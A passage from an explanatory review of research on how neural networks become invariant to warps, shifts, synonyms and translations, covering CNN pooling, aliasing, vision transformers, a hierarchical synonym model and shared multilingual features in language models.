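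Petrini and colleagues then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR10, from fully connected networks to EfficientNets. The correlation between log R and the log of the test error was 0.97. The error was roughly 0.2 × √R, so a network with a quarter of the R had about half the error. An EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet had both a lower R and a lower error than one with the same architecture trained only on CIFAR10.

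Even a correlation this strong could have a common cause. Extracting better features may make it easier for a network to discard their exact positions, in which case good features would explain both the low error and the low R. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) proposes a model of image data in which accuracy and stability to warps improve together as the training set grows. The model also predicts that networks become less sensitive to swaps between interchangeable low-level features, but the paper had no procedure for measuring this on real images.

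Petrini and colleagues measured sensitivity to warps and sensitivity to noise separately, dividing each by the typical difference between the outputs for two images. Unexpectedly, sensitivity to noise always increased with more training data, while sensitivity to warps rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither quantity predicted the error nearly as well as their ratio did. A good classifier can therefore still be sensitive to some small changes, such as noise.

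Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate network has to change its output steeply near the boundary between two classes, which makes it sensitive to most small changes in its input. A network that is already insensitive to warps needs fewer examples to learn where those steep changes belong.

### Spatial and channel pooling in trained networks

Near any one pixel, a smooth deformation amounts to a small shift combined with a small stretch, rotation or shear. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023) describe a mechanism for each part.

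Spatial pooling handles the shift by averaging neighbouring positions, which discards the exact location of a feature. A network can learn to do this without a pooling layer, since a convolutional filter with nine equal weights averages a 3 × 3 patch. Channel pooling can handle the rest of the deformation by adding up channels whose filters are, for example, rotated copies of each other, much as the dog-head circuit combines its left-facing and right-facing detectors.

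Tomasini and colleagues separated the effects of spatial and channel pooling in trained networks by randomly rewiring the connections between the channels of successive layers, leaving the weights inside each filter unchanged. This destroys channel pooling and preserves spatial pooling. After the rewiring, R would fall with depth as before if the networks relied only on spatial pooling, and would stay flat if they relied only on channel pooling. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, R still fell, but by less, so both kinds of pooling contribute.

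Rewiring also scrambles the features that the channels compute together, so the gap between the two curves is not a precise measure of how much channel pooling contributes. In a second test, Tomasini and colleagues split each filter into nine patterns, from uniform to rapidly varying, and measured the strength of each pattern. In an 11-layer VGG trained on CIFAR10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother during training, as spatial pooling requires. Those in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not, and these were the layers where rewiring made the most difference. On ImageNet, the filters became smoother in every layer except the first.

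### A task with two lit pixels

Real photographs involve both mechanisms, so Tomasini and colleagues designed a task for which spatial pooling is enough. Each image is blank except for two lit pixels, and the label depends on whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. No image has a distance very close to the threshold, so moving each pixel by one step doesn't change the label. A network can solve the task by sliding a window about as wide as the threshold over the image, adding up the pixel values inside it, and checking whether the total ever reaches the value of two lit pixels.

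Trained networks learned essentially this solution. Rewiring their channels had almost no effect on R, so channel pooling contributed very little. In a simple one-dimensional version, training changed the average first-layer filter from about (0.013, 0.002, −0.007) to about (0.293, 0.261, 0.293), which is nearly uniform. Across many architectures, the error on this task rose with sensitivity to warps and fell with sensitivity to noise, as it did on photographs.

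The task is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each uniform filter spreads a lit pixel over its neighbours, producing after k layers a bell-shaped bump whose width A grows like √k. Moving a wide bump by one step changes it less than moving a narrow one. Tomasini and colleagues show that the sensitivity to warps falls as 1/A², while the sensitivity to noise grows in proportion to A. Doubling the width cuts R, the ratio of warp sensitivity to noise sensitivity, to an eighth of its value.

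In a second version, the label depends on whether both pixels lie in the same block, and the network pools over non-overlapping blocks. Moving a pixel one step now matters only if it crosses a block border, and the share of pixels next to a border falls as 1/A. Sensitivity to noise again grows with A, so doubling A cuts R to a quarter. Trained networks followed both predictions through most layers.

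### Why rectified noise piles up

A network that averages over wider and wider areas becomes more sensitive to noise, even though averaging normally reduces noise. Tomasini and colleagues trace this to ReLU.

Suppose 100 blank pixels each receive noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The values mostly cancel when added directly, so their total is typically about 10 away from zero. If ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, each pixel contributes 1 or 0, and the total is about 50. Over n pixels, the raw total's typical size grows like √n, while the rectified total grows like n. After the first ReLU, no negative values remain to cancel the positive ones, so every further round of spatial pooling adds them up.

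An odd activation function reverses the sign of its output when the sign of its input is reversed. One example is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Negative noise passes through it as easily as positive noise, so the two can still cancel. When Tomasini and colleagues trained networks with tanh on the two-pixel task, sensitivity to noise stayed almost flat through most of the layers, and sensitivity to warps was similar to that of the ReLU networks in the early layers. R therefore fell less with tanh than with ReLU, even though the tanh networks were more robust to noise. Because a low R can come from high sensitivity to noise, its denominator, comparisons between networks with different activation functions need to allow for this.

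The evidence for this account of noise comes mainly from the toy task. Its images are almost entirely blank, the case in which ReLU removes half of the noise. To check how sensitivity grows with A, Tomasini and colleagues also added noise that they had already rectified, because ordinary noise did not clearly show the predicted growth at the depths they used. That check confirms that positive noise accumulates, but it does not test whether the network itself rectifies the noise. The tanh comparison is better evidence for the role of ReLU, although the tanh networks learned a less pure form of spatial pooling. Tomasini and colleagues left open whether changing the activation function would make a photograph classifier more robust without reducing its accuracy.

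### Why a stride breaks shift invariance

Spatial pooling makes a network less sensitive to shifts, but few convolutional networks are exactly invariant to them. Most use a stride to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second position. In the four-pixel example, the filter's response to the image was (2,7,3,0), and a shift by one step changed it to (0,2,7,3). The table shows what happens when the layer keeps only positions 1 and 3, with and without a blur beforehand. The blur, (1,2,1)/4, replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

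| | Original | Shifted by one | Maxima | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full map | (2, 7, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 7, 3) | 7 and 7 | 12 and 12 |
| Positions 1 and 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 7) | 3 and 7 | 5 and 7 |
| Positions 1 and 3 after the blur | (2.75, 3.25) | (1.25, 4.75) | 3.25 and 4.75 | 6 and 6 |

Without the blur, the peak of 7 falls on a discarded position in the original image and on a kept one in the shifted image. Blurring spreads part of the peak to its neighbours, so some of it is always kept. The maxima move closer together. The sums become equal because blurring adds a quarter of each discarded value to the kept position on either side, so the kept positions add up to half of the full total whichever way the image has shifted.

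The underlying problem is aliasing, in which fine detail in a signal shows up as a false coarse pattern because the samples are too far apart to follow it. To avoid this, the sampling theorem requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency present. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that if a response map is smooth enough to satisfy the theorem, the sum over the kept positions does not change under shifts. Convolutional networks generally do nothing to ensure that their response maps are this smooth.

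If an image shifts by a whole multiple of the stride, the same values land on kept positions again. Shifting the example by two steps gives (3,0,2,7), and the maximum at positions 1 and 3 is still 3. But strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2, whose combined stride is 60 in each direction, Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

In tests of pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moving the crop by one pixel changed the top label for 5 to 14 per cent of the images, depending on the network and the software package it came from. When each photograph was shrunk and placed on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the top label for 11 to 29 per cent. The output of classifiers trained on the early layers changed less than 5 per cent of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

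That last result seems to contradict the finding that R falls with depth. Petrini and colleagues point out that these tests either produced images unlike those in the training set or pushed part of the scene out of view, while their warps do neither. The measures also differ. R compares typical changes in the output with the effect of noise, whereas the top label can flip after a small change if two labels have nearly equal scores. But Azulay and Weiss also found large changes in the top class's score, so near-ties do not fully explain the result.

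Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows that a small shift can change the values max pooling produces. Pooling the signal (0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1) in pairs with a stride of 2 gives (0,1,0,1), but shifting the signal by one step first gives (1,1,1,1). Zhang proposes taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result and only then discarding positions. This reduces the sensitivity to shifts but doesn't eliminate it, partly because activation functions such as ReLU add sharp corners to the signal, creating new fine detail after the blur.

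Another remedy is Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps the set of positions with the most energy, or sum of squared values (reviewed in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, 2026). For (2,7,3,0), positions 2 and 4 have an energy of 49 and positions 1 and 3 have 13, so it keeps (7,0). For (0,2,7,3), it keeps positions 1 and 3, which hold (0,7). The maximum is 7 both times. This invariance is guaranteed only for whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edge, as they do on the ring.

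### Shifts in recent architectures

Aliasing remains a problem. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that averaging over the whole final feature map makes VGG-based networks much less sensitive to shifts, but their accuracy still peaks when the shift is a multiple of the pooling stride and dips in between. Standard U-Nets, which shrink an image and then enlarge it again, are only approximately equivariant to shifts, so *UNet-AF* (2026) applies anti-aliasing filters throughout the network.

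Vision transformers have a similar weakness, since cutting an image into patches is a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modifies a transformer called XCiT by filtering its downsampling steps and activation functions and using shift-equivariant attention. The table gives ImageNet results for the small version. Consistency is the percentage of images whose predicted label stays the same after a random wrap-around shift. In the worst-case column, an image counts as correct only if the predicted label is right for every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction.

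| Small XCiT | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 487 hours |

The alias-free version lost almost no accuracy but took seven times as long to train. It also did better than the unmodified XCiT and three other transformers on shifts that push part of the scene out of view, as camera movement can.

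Exact guarantees do not hold for realistic shifts of that kind, because new pixels enter at one edge. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested several large models on such shifts of one pixel. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a huge image collection, some one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for about 7 per cent of images. They also used the model's internal representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and a one-pixel shift could change which picture was chosen for about 38 per cent of images. This second test is demanding, since many pictures of one class may be almost equally similar. An alias-free convolutional network did better, at about 3 per cent on the first test and 10 per cent on the second, although its overall accuracy was lower.

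DINOv2 looks far more stable in *What DINO saw* (2026). A wrap-around shift barely changed how well a simple classifier on top of the model could outline objects (a score of 0.760 against 0.762), whereas turning the image upside down cut the score to 0.476. The two findings are compatible because an average score can stay the same while individual predictions change.

These newer tests concern only shifts, the simplest kind of warp. The most recent architecture for which Petrini, Tomasini and their colleagues measured relative stability was EfficientNet, from 2019. No one appears to have tested whether R predicts the error of the architectures of 2025 and 2026.

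## How do networks learn that different parts or words are interchangeable?

Some harmless changes replace one part of an input with an equivalent part, whereas a small warp only moves the parts of an image. A dog with floppy ears instead of pointed ones is still a dog, and a sentence keeps its meaning if "large" replaces "big". No shift, rotation or warp turns "big" into "large", so a network can only learn that the two words are interchangeable from how they are used.

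### Classes that expand into parts

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of learning with artificial data from their Random Hierarchy Model. The model generates each input from its label. The class expands into s high-level features, each of these expands into s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every class and every feature has m alternative expansions, or synonyms, and the model picks one at random each time. It also draws the expansion rules at random, but only once. No two features share an expansion, so an input always has exactly one correct label. The network receives only the bottom level and the label.

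A small case has two classes, two levels, groups of two and two synonyms for everything:

| | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | X Y | Y Z |
| Class 2 | Y X | Z Z |
| X | ab | ca |
| Y | bb | ac |
| Z | cb | ba |

Class 1 might expand into X Y, then X into ab and Y into ac, which gives the input abac. Each class can expand in two ways, and so can each of the two features below it, so each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs.

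Swapping both pairs in abac for their synonyms gives cabb. Every letter has changed, but the input still belongs to class 1. But bbcb belongs to class 1 and cbcb to class 2, even though they differ by only one letter. So a method that treats similar-looking inputs alike would do badly here.

### Finding synonyms by counting

The labels reveal which pairs are synonyms. This table sorts the 16 possible inputs by their first pair:

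| First pair | Stands for | Inputs in class 1 | Inputs in class 2 | Share in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | X | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| ca | X | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| bb | Y | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| ac | Y | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| cb | Z | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| ba | Z | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Synonyms have equal shares because the class depends only on the feature they stand for. Different features usually have different shares because the rules are random. Someone who knew nothing about the rules could use the shares to sort the six pairs into three groups, replace each pair with its group's symbol, and repeat the process a level up. The four letters would become two symbols, then a class.

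Gradient descent can do the same counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that receives only one group of features and has a separate input for every possible group. All its first-layer weights start at 1. In the first step of training, the weight for a group changes by an amount that depends only on how often the group occurs with each class. For example, suppose a hidden unit has output weights of +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. After one step of size 1 on the first pairs of all 16 inputs, its weights for ab and ca rise to 1.125, those for bb and ac stay at 1, and those for cb and ba fall to 0.875, so the unit now responds identically to synonyms.

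This method fails if the counts carry no information. If class 1 expanded into X X or Y Y, and class 2 into X Y or Y X, every pair would occur equally often in both classes. Cagnetta and colleagues generated larger datasets with this property. Deep convolutional networks trained on them did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs.

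### How many examples it takes

A real training set contains only a sample of the possible inputs, so two synonyms will have slightly different shares by chance. A network can recognize them as synonyms once these chance differences are smaller than the real differences between features.

Suppose there are n classes and v features at each level, which makes mv possible groups at the bottom. For a given class and position, L successive choices among m synonyms determine the group, so there are mᴸ ways to arrive at one. Each group gets mᴸ/(mv) of them on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies around this average by a relative amount of about 1/√(mᴸ/(mv)), and this variation is the real difference between features. In a training set of P examples, about P/(nmv) combine a given class with a given group, so the relative chance error is about 1/√(P/(nmv)). The two are equal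 when

P = n × mᴸ

The number of features, v, cancels out. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms and 3 levels, the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. If the groups are pairs, there are 8⁸ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the network needs to see one in 4,096. A fourth level would increase the number of examples needed eightfold, to 32,768, and the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion.

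Experiments agreed with the formula. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers learned the task from about n × mᴸ examples, and fully connected networks with more than L layers behaved similarly. Fully connected networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where they do not learn new features, also needed impractically large training sets.

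To test whether the hidden layers had become invariant, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every group at a chosen level with a random synonym. They measured the squared change in a layer's activations and divided it by the typical squared difference between that layer's activations for two unrelated inputs. Like normalized variance, this ratio is 0 for a perfectly invariant layer. The ratio fell as the training set grew, and the curves for tasks with different numbers of synonyms and levels coincided when they divided training-set size by n × mᴸ. Invariance therefore appeared at the same training-set size as accuracy. The second layer became invariant to swaps at the lowest level, the third to swaps one level up, and so on, all at this training-set size.

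Gradient descent may need more examples than other methods to find synonyms. Clustering, which would compare a group's shares across all classes at once, would need about √n × mᴸ examples, or 1,448 in the case above. Cagnetta and colleagues left open whether ordinary training can match this.

### What the model leaves out

For CIFAR10, which has 10 classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume 3 levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. This gives an estimate of 1,250 to 33,750 examples, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, without measurements from photographs, and tripling the number of synonyms multiplies the estimate by 27. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

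The model also simplifies how parts combine. Every expansion is equally common, although real synonyms can be rare. The rules contain no errors, and every part has a fixed place. Each group has only one meaning, but real words can have several. The French word "avocat" can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado", so its counts would mix the two meanings.

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing their prediction on synonyms in language models. Translations are a harder case than synonyms within a language. "House" and "casa" mean the same thing, but one usually appears among English words and the other among Spanish words, so counting their neighbours would not immediately group them together. A language model also can't discard the difference between the two words, because it has to continue the text in the right language.

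### The opposite of "small" in three languages

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. Most language models are transformers. Their layers use attention to move information between positions in the text, and other units to process each position separately.

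In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, gives the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to approximate the model's units with 30 million features. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer.

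The three diagrams are very similar. Features for smallness and opposites activate features for largeness, whatever the language. Other features track the language of the prompt and select the matching word. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a combination of invariant and equivariant circuits, since the idea of largeness stays the same while the answer changes with the language.

They tested the account by changing activations in the original model:

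- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

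The first replacement worked only when the new features were about four times as active as in their original prompt, and the published result used six times. The threshold was similar in all three languages, which supports a shared mechanism, but activations this strong do not occur naturally.

The features did not overlap completely. Of the 27 in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. One important step, from "opposite" to largeness, works partly by changing which tokens attention draws information from, and the method cannot trace that change.

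Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in at least one. If two versions activated 60 features each and shared 40, the overlap would be 40/80, or 50 per cent. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific.

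Overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's summary concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares a wider range of models and finds that those with greater multilingual ability tend to have a larger proportion of shared units. However, shared units and units exclusive to one language each make up only roughly 0.3 per cent of the total.

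In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness often connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models retrained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even without English or any other dominant language. This is evidence against the idea that shared features are, in general, really English ones.

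### Shared units during pretraining

Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, to find out whether the model's shared units started out as separate ones. The finished model alone does not show whether they did.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with about 560 million weights. They took sentences for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and machine-translated them into other languages. For each concept and language, they identified the 500 units whose activations best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. A concept's sets for different languages overlapped more as training went on, until any two shared about 83 of their 500 units. Most of this overlap was in the middle layers. The trend was the same in a BLOOM model more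 than ten times as large.

They then fixed the 500 units for a concept at their typical activations for that concept and let the model generate text from scratch. At step 10,000, the units identified from Spanish sentences produced mainly Spanish text. By step 400,000, the same procedure produced mostly English text, still about the chosen concept. The later units were evidently no longer tied to Spanish, although English again seems to have been the default. Units identified from Swahili sentences never produced Swahili text.

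In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed grammatical features through the training of the one-billion-weight version of BLOOM. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several models, on checkpoints taken after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, so they could compare a feature's effect on the model's grammatical choices at each stage. A detector of main verbs in English had 78 per cent of its total effect at the first checkpoint and 7 per cent at the last. Over the same period, languages written in the Latin alphabet came to share more of their ten most important features for matching verbs to subjects, though the overlap dipped slightly in the middle.

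Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as language-specific features merging into cross-lingual ones. In the evidence, some features lose importance while others gain it, which is not quite the same as merging. Some cross-lingual features also appeared early. One, which detects relative pronouns such as "that" and "que", worked in five languages and had almost equal effects at all three checkpoints.

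In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found no clear language-specific stage in EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They averaged the activations for a concept, such as "mill", across translation prompts in many language pairs. They inserted the result while the model was translating another word, such as "skirt", between two languages that had not contributed to the average. If the model then produces the word for "mill" in the output language, the average must carry the concept in a form the model can use for that language.

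For most language pairs, this worked at least as well as ordinary translation, even at early checkpoints. Activations from an English-only prompt had no consistent advantage. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concept spaces do not form much earlier than shared ones.

The timing of the checkpoints may largely explain the difference from BLOOM. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so its 26 checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. Bayazit and colleagues' first two checkpoints, at 6 and 55 billion tokens, would both fall within the first interval. EuroLLM's training data also included translated text, which could have encouraged sharing from the beginning.

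Much more frequent checkpoints reveal an earlier stage. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on nine languages, without deliberately including translations, and saved it every 185 million tokens. At first, the model often copied the word it was asked to translate or one of the examples in the prompt, and such errors reached 56.3 per cent of its outputs. The first words it translated correctly were those that are the same in both languages. It correctly translated between words with no tokens in common only after about 11 billion tokens of training.

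Copying sometimes misled the model. It translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as the French "irréparable" instead of "erroné", apparently because it had copied the token "irr" and continued in French. Körner and colleagues attribute the later translations to a shared concept space. The timing is consistent with this, but accuracy reached only 32.1 per cent by the end of training, so they were observing an early version of the ability.

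Adding translated text to the training data seems to make little difference to how much a model's representations are shared between languages by the end of training. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models on 200 billion tokens each, with translated sentence pairs making up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the data. The correlation between the representations of a sentence and its translation was about the same in all four models, peaking at around 0.7. The pairs may have sped up sharing early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of language-specific units. With a moderately strict threshold, the model trained without pairs had 4,666 units specific to Finnish, and the others had about 4,500.

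### Union over cases or shared code?

A network can have both a union over cases, which is a way of wiring units together, and a shared code, which is a property of the resulting activations. In the simplified network that Cagnetta and colleagues analysed, each hidden unit is a union because it has equal weights from all the synonyms of a feature. The hidden layer therefore has the same activations for every synonym, which is a shared code.

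A shared code can also arise without a union of separate cases. The Spanish word "incorrectamente" is spelled the same in Portuguese, so both languages can use the same tokens from the start. But "small", "petit" and "小" are different inputs, so the network has to combine them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do this with a union and then its reverse. Different words activate the same features in the middle layers, and language-tracking features then help turn the shared meaning back into a particular word. This second step resembles the invariant-to-equivariant circuits in InceptionV1. Lindsey and colleagues traced each prompt separately, so their evidence for a union comes from comparing three diagrams. That is less direct than the evidence for the dog-head circuit, where weights from both pathways enter one unit.

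The checkpoint studies support a shared code more clearly than a union. Riemenschneider and Frank trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a text from each layer of BLOOM-560M. At step 1,000, the classifiers did well on every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had dipped in the middle layers and recovered towards the end, as expected if the model converts words to a shared code and back. However, accuracy had also fallen to 57 per cent in the first layer, which a union doesn't easily explain, because the languages should still be separate there. Leino and Tiedemann found the more expected pattern, with the most language-specific units in the first and last few layers.

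Some measures of sharing do not establish a shared code in the strict sense. Leino and Tiedemann report that in the most language-neutral layers of their models, close to 60 per cent of units barely distinguish English from Finnish, but this would also be true of a unit that responds to nothing. Their correlation measure is more informative because it compares translations with randomly paired sentences. However, it is unaffected by any linear transformation between the two sets of activations, so a model could score well even if it used different units for English and Finnish.

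Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that this is a real possibility. They compared models that were each trained on a single language and shared no units. A single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, could map one model's activations onto another's. In the terms used for images, this is equivariance in the wider sense, not invariance, because changing the language changed the activations predictably. Zhou and colleagues argue that the similarity comes from the structure of language and the information it carries. If so, a multilingual model has an easier task, because the codes it has to bring together already have similar shapes.

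The tests of individual units and features are therefore better evidence of a shared code, and they consistently show that the sharing is partial. In BLOOM-560M, about five-sixths of the units most closely associated with a concept differ between any two languages. In the grammatical study of BLOOM, most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages responded to punctuation or parentheses. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Hindi's complex agreement is one reason. A Hindi verb can agree with its object as well as its subject, and the most important Hindi features carried more information about the object than the English or French ones did.

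Greater sharing does not necessarily help a model learn, either. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with about a billion weights each on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English paired with one of the others. They varied only the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. All seven tokenizers had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, but one covered 419 languages, which left few tokens for each, while the other six covered between two and twenty.

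They measured alignment by how often a sentence's closest match in the other language was its true translation. The more specialized tokenizers generally increased alignment in the first half of the network. In the English–German models, alignment first reached 90 per cent at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one.

To measure the benefit of a second language, von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a monolingual one that had seen the same amount of text in the tested language. The bilingual model had also seen an equal amount in its other language. The choice of tokenizer changed this benefit by less than half a percentage point on average. Adding English helped with French, made little difference to German, and made the models slightly worse at Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer they used. A model can thus represent two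 languages more similarly without getting better at predicting text in either.

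## Does an invariance come from the data or from the architecture?

A network has to learn from examples that "small" and "petit" share a meaning, but a designer can write down the rule for shifts and rotations in advance and build it into the network. The network might also learn the same invariance from varied examples, so if a trained network is invariant to shifts, either the architecture or the data could be the reason.

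The convolution in the four-pixel example uses two weights, 1 and 2, at every position. A fully connected layer with four inputs and four outputs has 16 separate weights. It can compute the same function with four weights of 1, four of 2 and eight of 0, but training isn't guaranteed to find these values. Data augmentation lies between the two approaches, because the designer chooses the transformation but the network still has to learn the invariance.

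### Before and after training

Any invariance that a network has before training must come from its architecture. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, therefore compared trained and untrained versions of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs. They took the activations just before the output layer and calculated

invariance = (b − d) ÷ b

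where d is the distance between the activations for an image and for its transformed copy, and b is the typical distance for two unrelated images. If d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the invariance is 0.8. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means that the transformed copy is as far from the original as an unrelated image is.

The untrained vision transformer was more invariant to shifts than the untrained ResNet, which was only equivariant. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and shear. It did not change their average invariance to zooming in. The usual augmentation, random crops and flips, slightly increased invariance to shifts and had little or no consistent effect on the rest. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the training data are the main source of invariance.

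Augmentation had a much larger effect on accuracy:

| Augmentation of the training images | Accuracy of ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.49 |
| Central crops of random size | 67.84 |
| Shifts of up to 30% | 69.14 |
| Crops of random size and position | 70.05 |

Shifts alone provided 5.65 of the 6.56 points gained from random crops. This is surprising for a convolutional network, whose design is supposed to handle shifts already.

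### Which variations ImageNet contains

If invariance comes from the data, networks should become invariant to whatever varies in the data. ImageNet has no labels for lighting or pose, so Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for its main variations with a similarity search. They took two images from the same class, transformed one of them, and checked whether this made a network's activations for the two more similar:

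change = (similarity after − similarity before) ÷ similarity before

Suppose that brightening one photograph of a dog raises its similarity to another from 0.50 to 0.52. This 4 per cent increase suggests that brightness accounts for some of the difference between the photographs.

No transformation raised the similarity in every class. The best single transformation raised it by 0.02 per cent on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas choosing the best one for each class raised it by 3.36 per cent. Of the top transformations, 78 per cent changed appearance and 22 per cent changed geometry. Rotation raised the similarity most for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no right way up. Applying the same augmentation to every class may therefore suit some classes badly. Random crops reduced accuracy for about 12 per cent of classes, in one case by 22 percentage points. Bouchacourt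 and colleagues found no clear pattern in which classes lost accuracy.

Transformations to which training had increased invariance were much more likely than others to be among a class's top five. This is the main evidence that networks learn the invariances their data require, including invariance to changes in appearance absent from the augmentation.

Some of this agreement may come from the method, because the search uses a trained network's activations. A transformation that the network is invariant to leaves the similarity unchanged, while most others reduce it on average. Such transformations would therefore tend to rank higher whatever the photographs contained. Bouchacourt and colleagues reduced this bias by searching with a network trained without augmentation. The bias also can't explain why some transformations raised the similarity, since even complete invariance would only leave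 it unchanged.

### The Lie derivative across 410 models

Two networks are too few to support a general claim about architectures. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. If gₜ is a shift by t pixels, the Lie derivative of a network f at image x is

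Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)], evaluated at t = 0

To compute the derivative, we shift the image by t, run the network, shift the output back, and measure how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero. For an exactly equivariant network, the result doesn't change, so the derivative is zero. A classifier's scores have no position in space, so we don't shift them back, and the derivative is the rate at which the scores change as the image shifts.

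Gruver and colleagues get one number for a network by squaring the derivative of each output, averaging over the outputs, and then averaging over images. If shifting an image changes the scores for two labels at rates of +0.1 and −0.1 per pixel, the error for that image is (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers with the same accuracy showed no significant difference in this error. In both groups, more accurate networks had lower errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Two other measures, which used shifts of up to ten pixels, showed similar trends. Larger models, larger training sets and newer training methods tended to reduce the error, often by more than adding Zhang's blur to a ResNet-50 did.

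The Lie derivative also divides the total error among the layers. In convolutional networks, much of it came from downsampling and activation functions. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from cutting the image into patches. All of these steps can cause aliasing.

A network can get a low error because its scores vary little, as Quiroga and colleagues' untrained network did, so a training method that only made a network less confident would appear to help. This matters for one of Gruver and colleagues' examples, in which a new training method sharply reduced the error of a ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network. The method included Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images and have no obvious connection to shifts. The error agrees with other measures, which is some reassurance, but one of them counts how often the top label stays the same when the image is shifted.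 A network that labels both the original and the shifted image correctly always passes this test, so accurate networks have an advantage.

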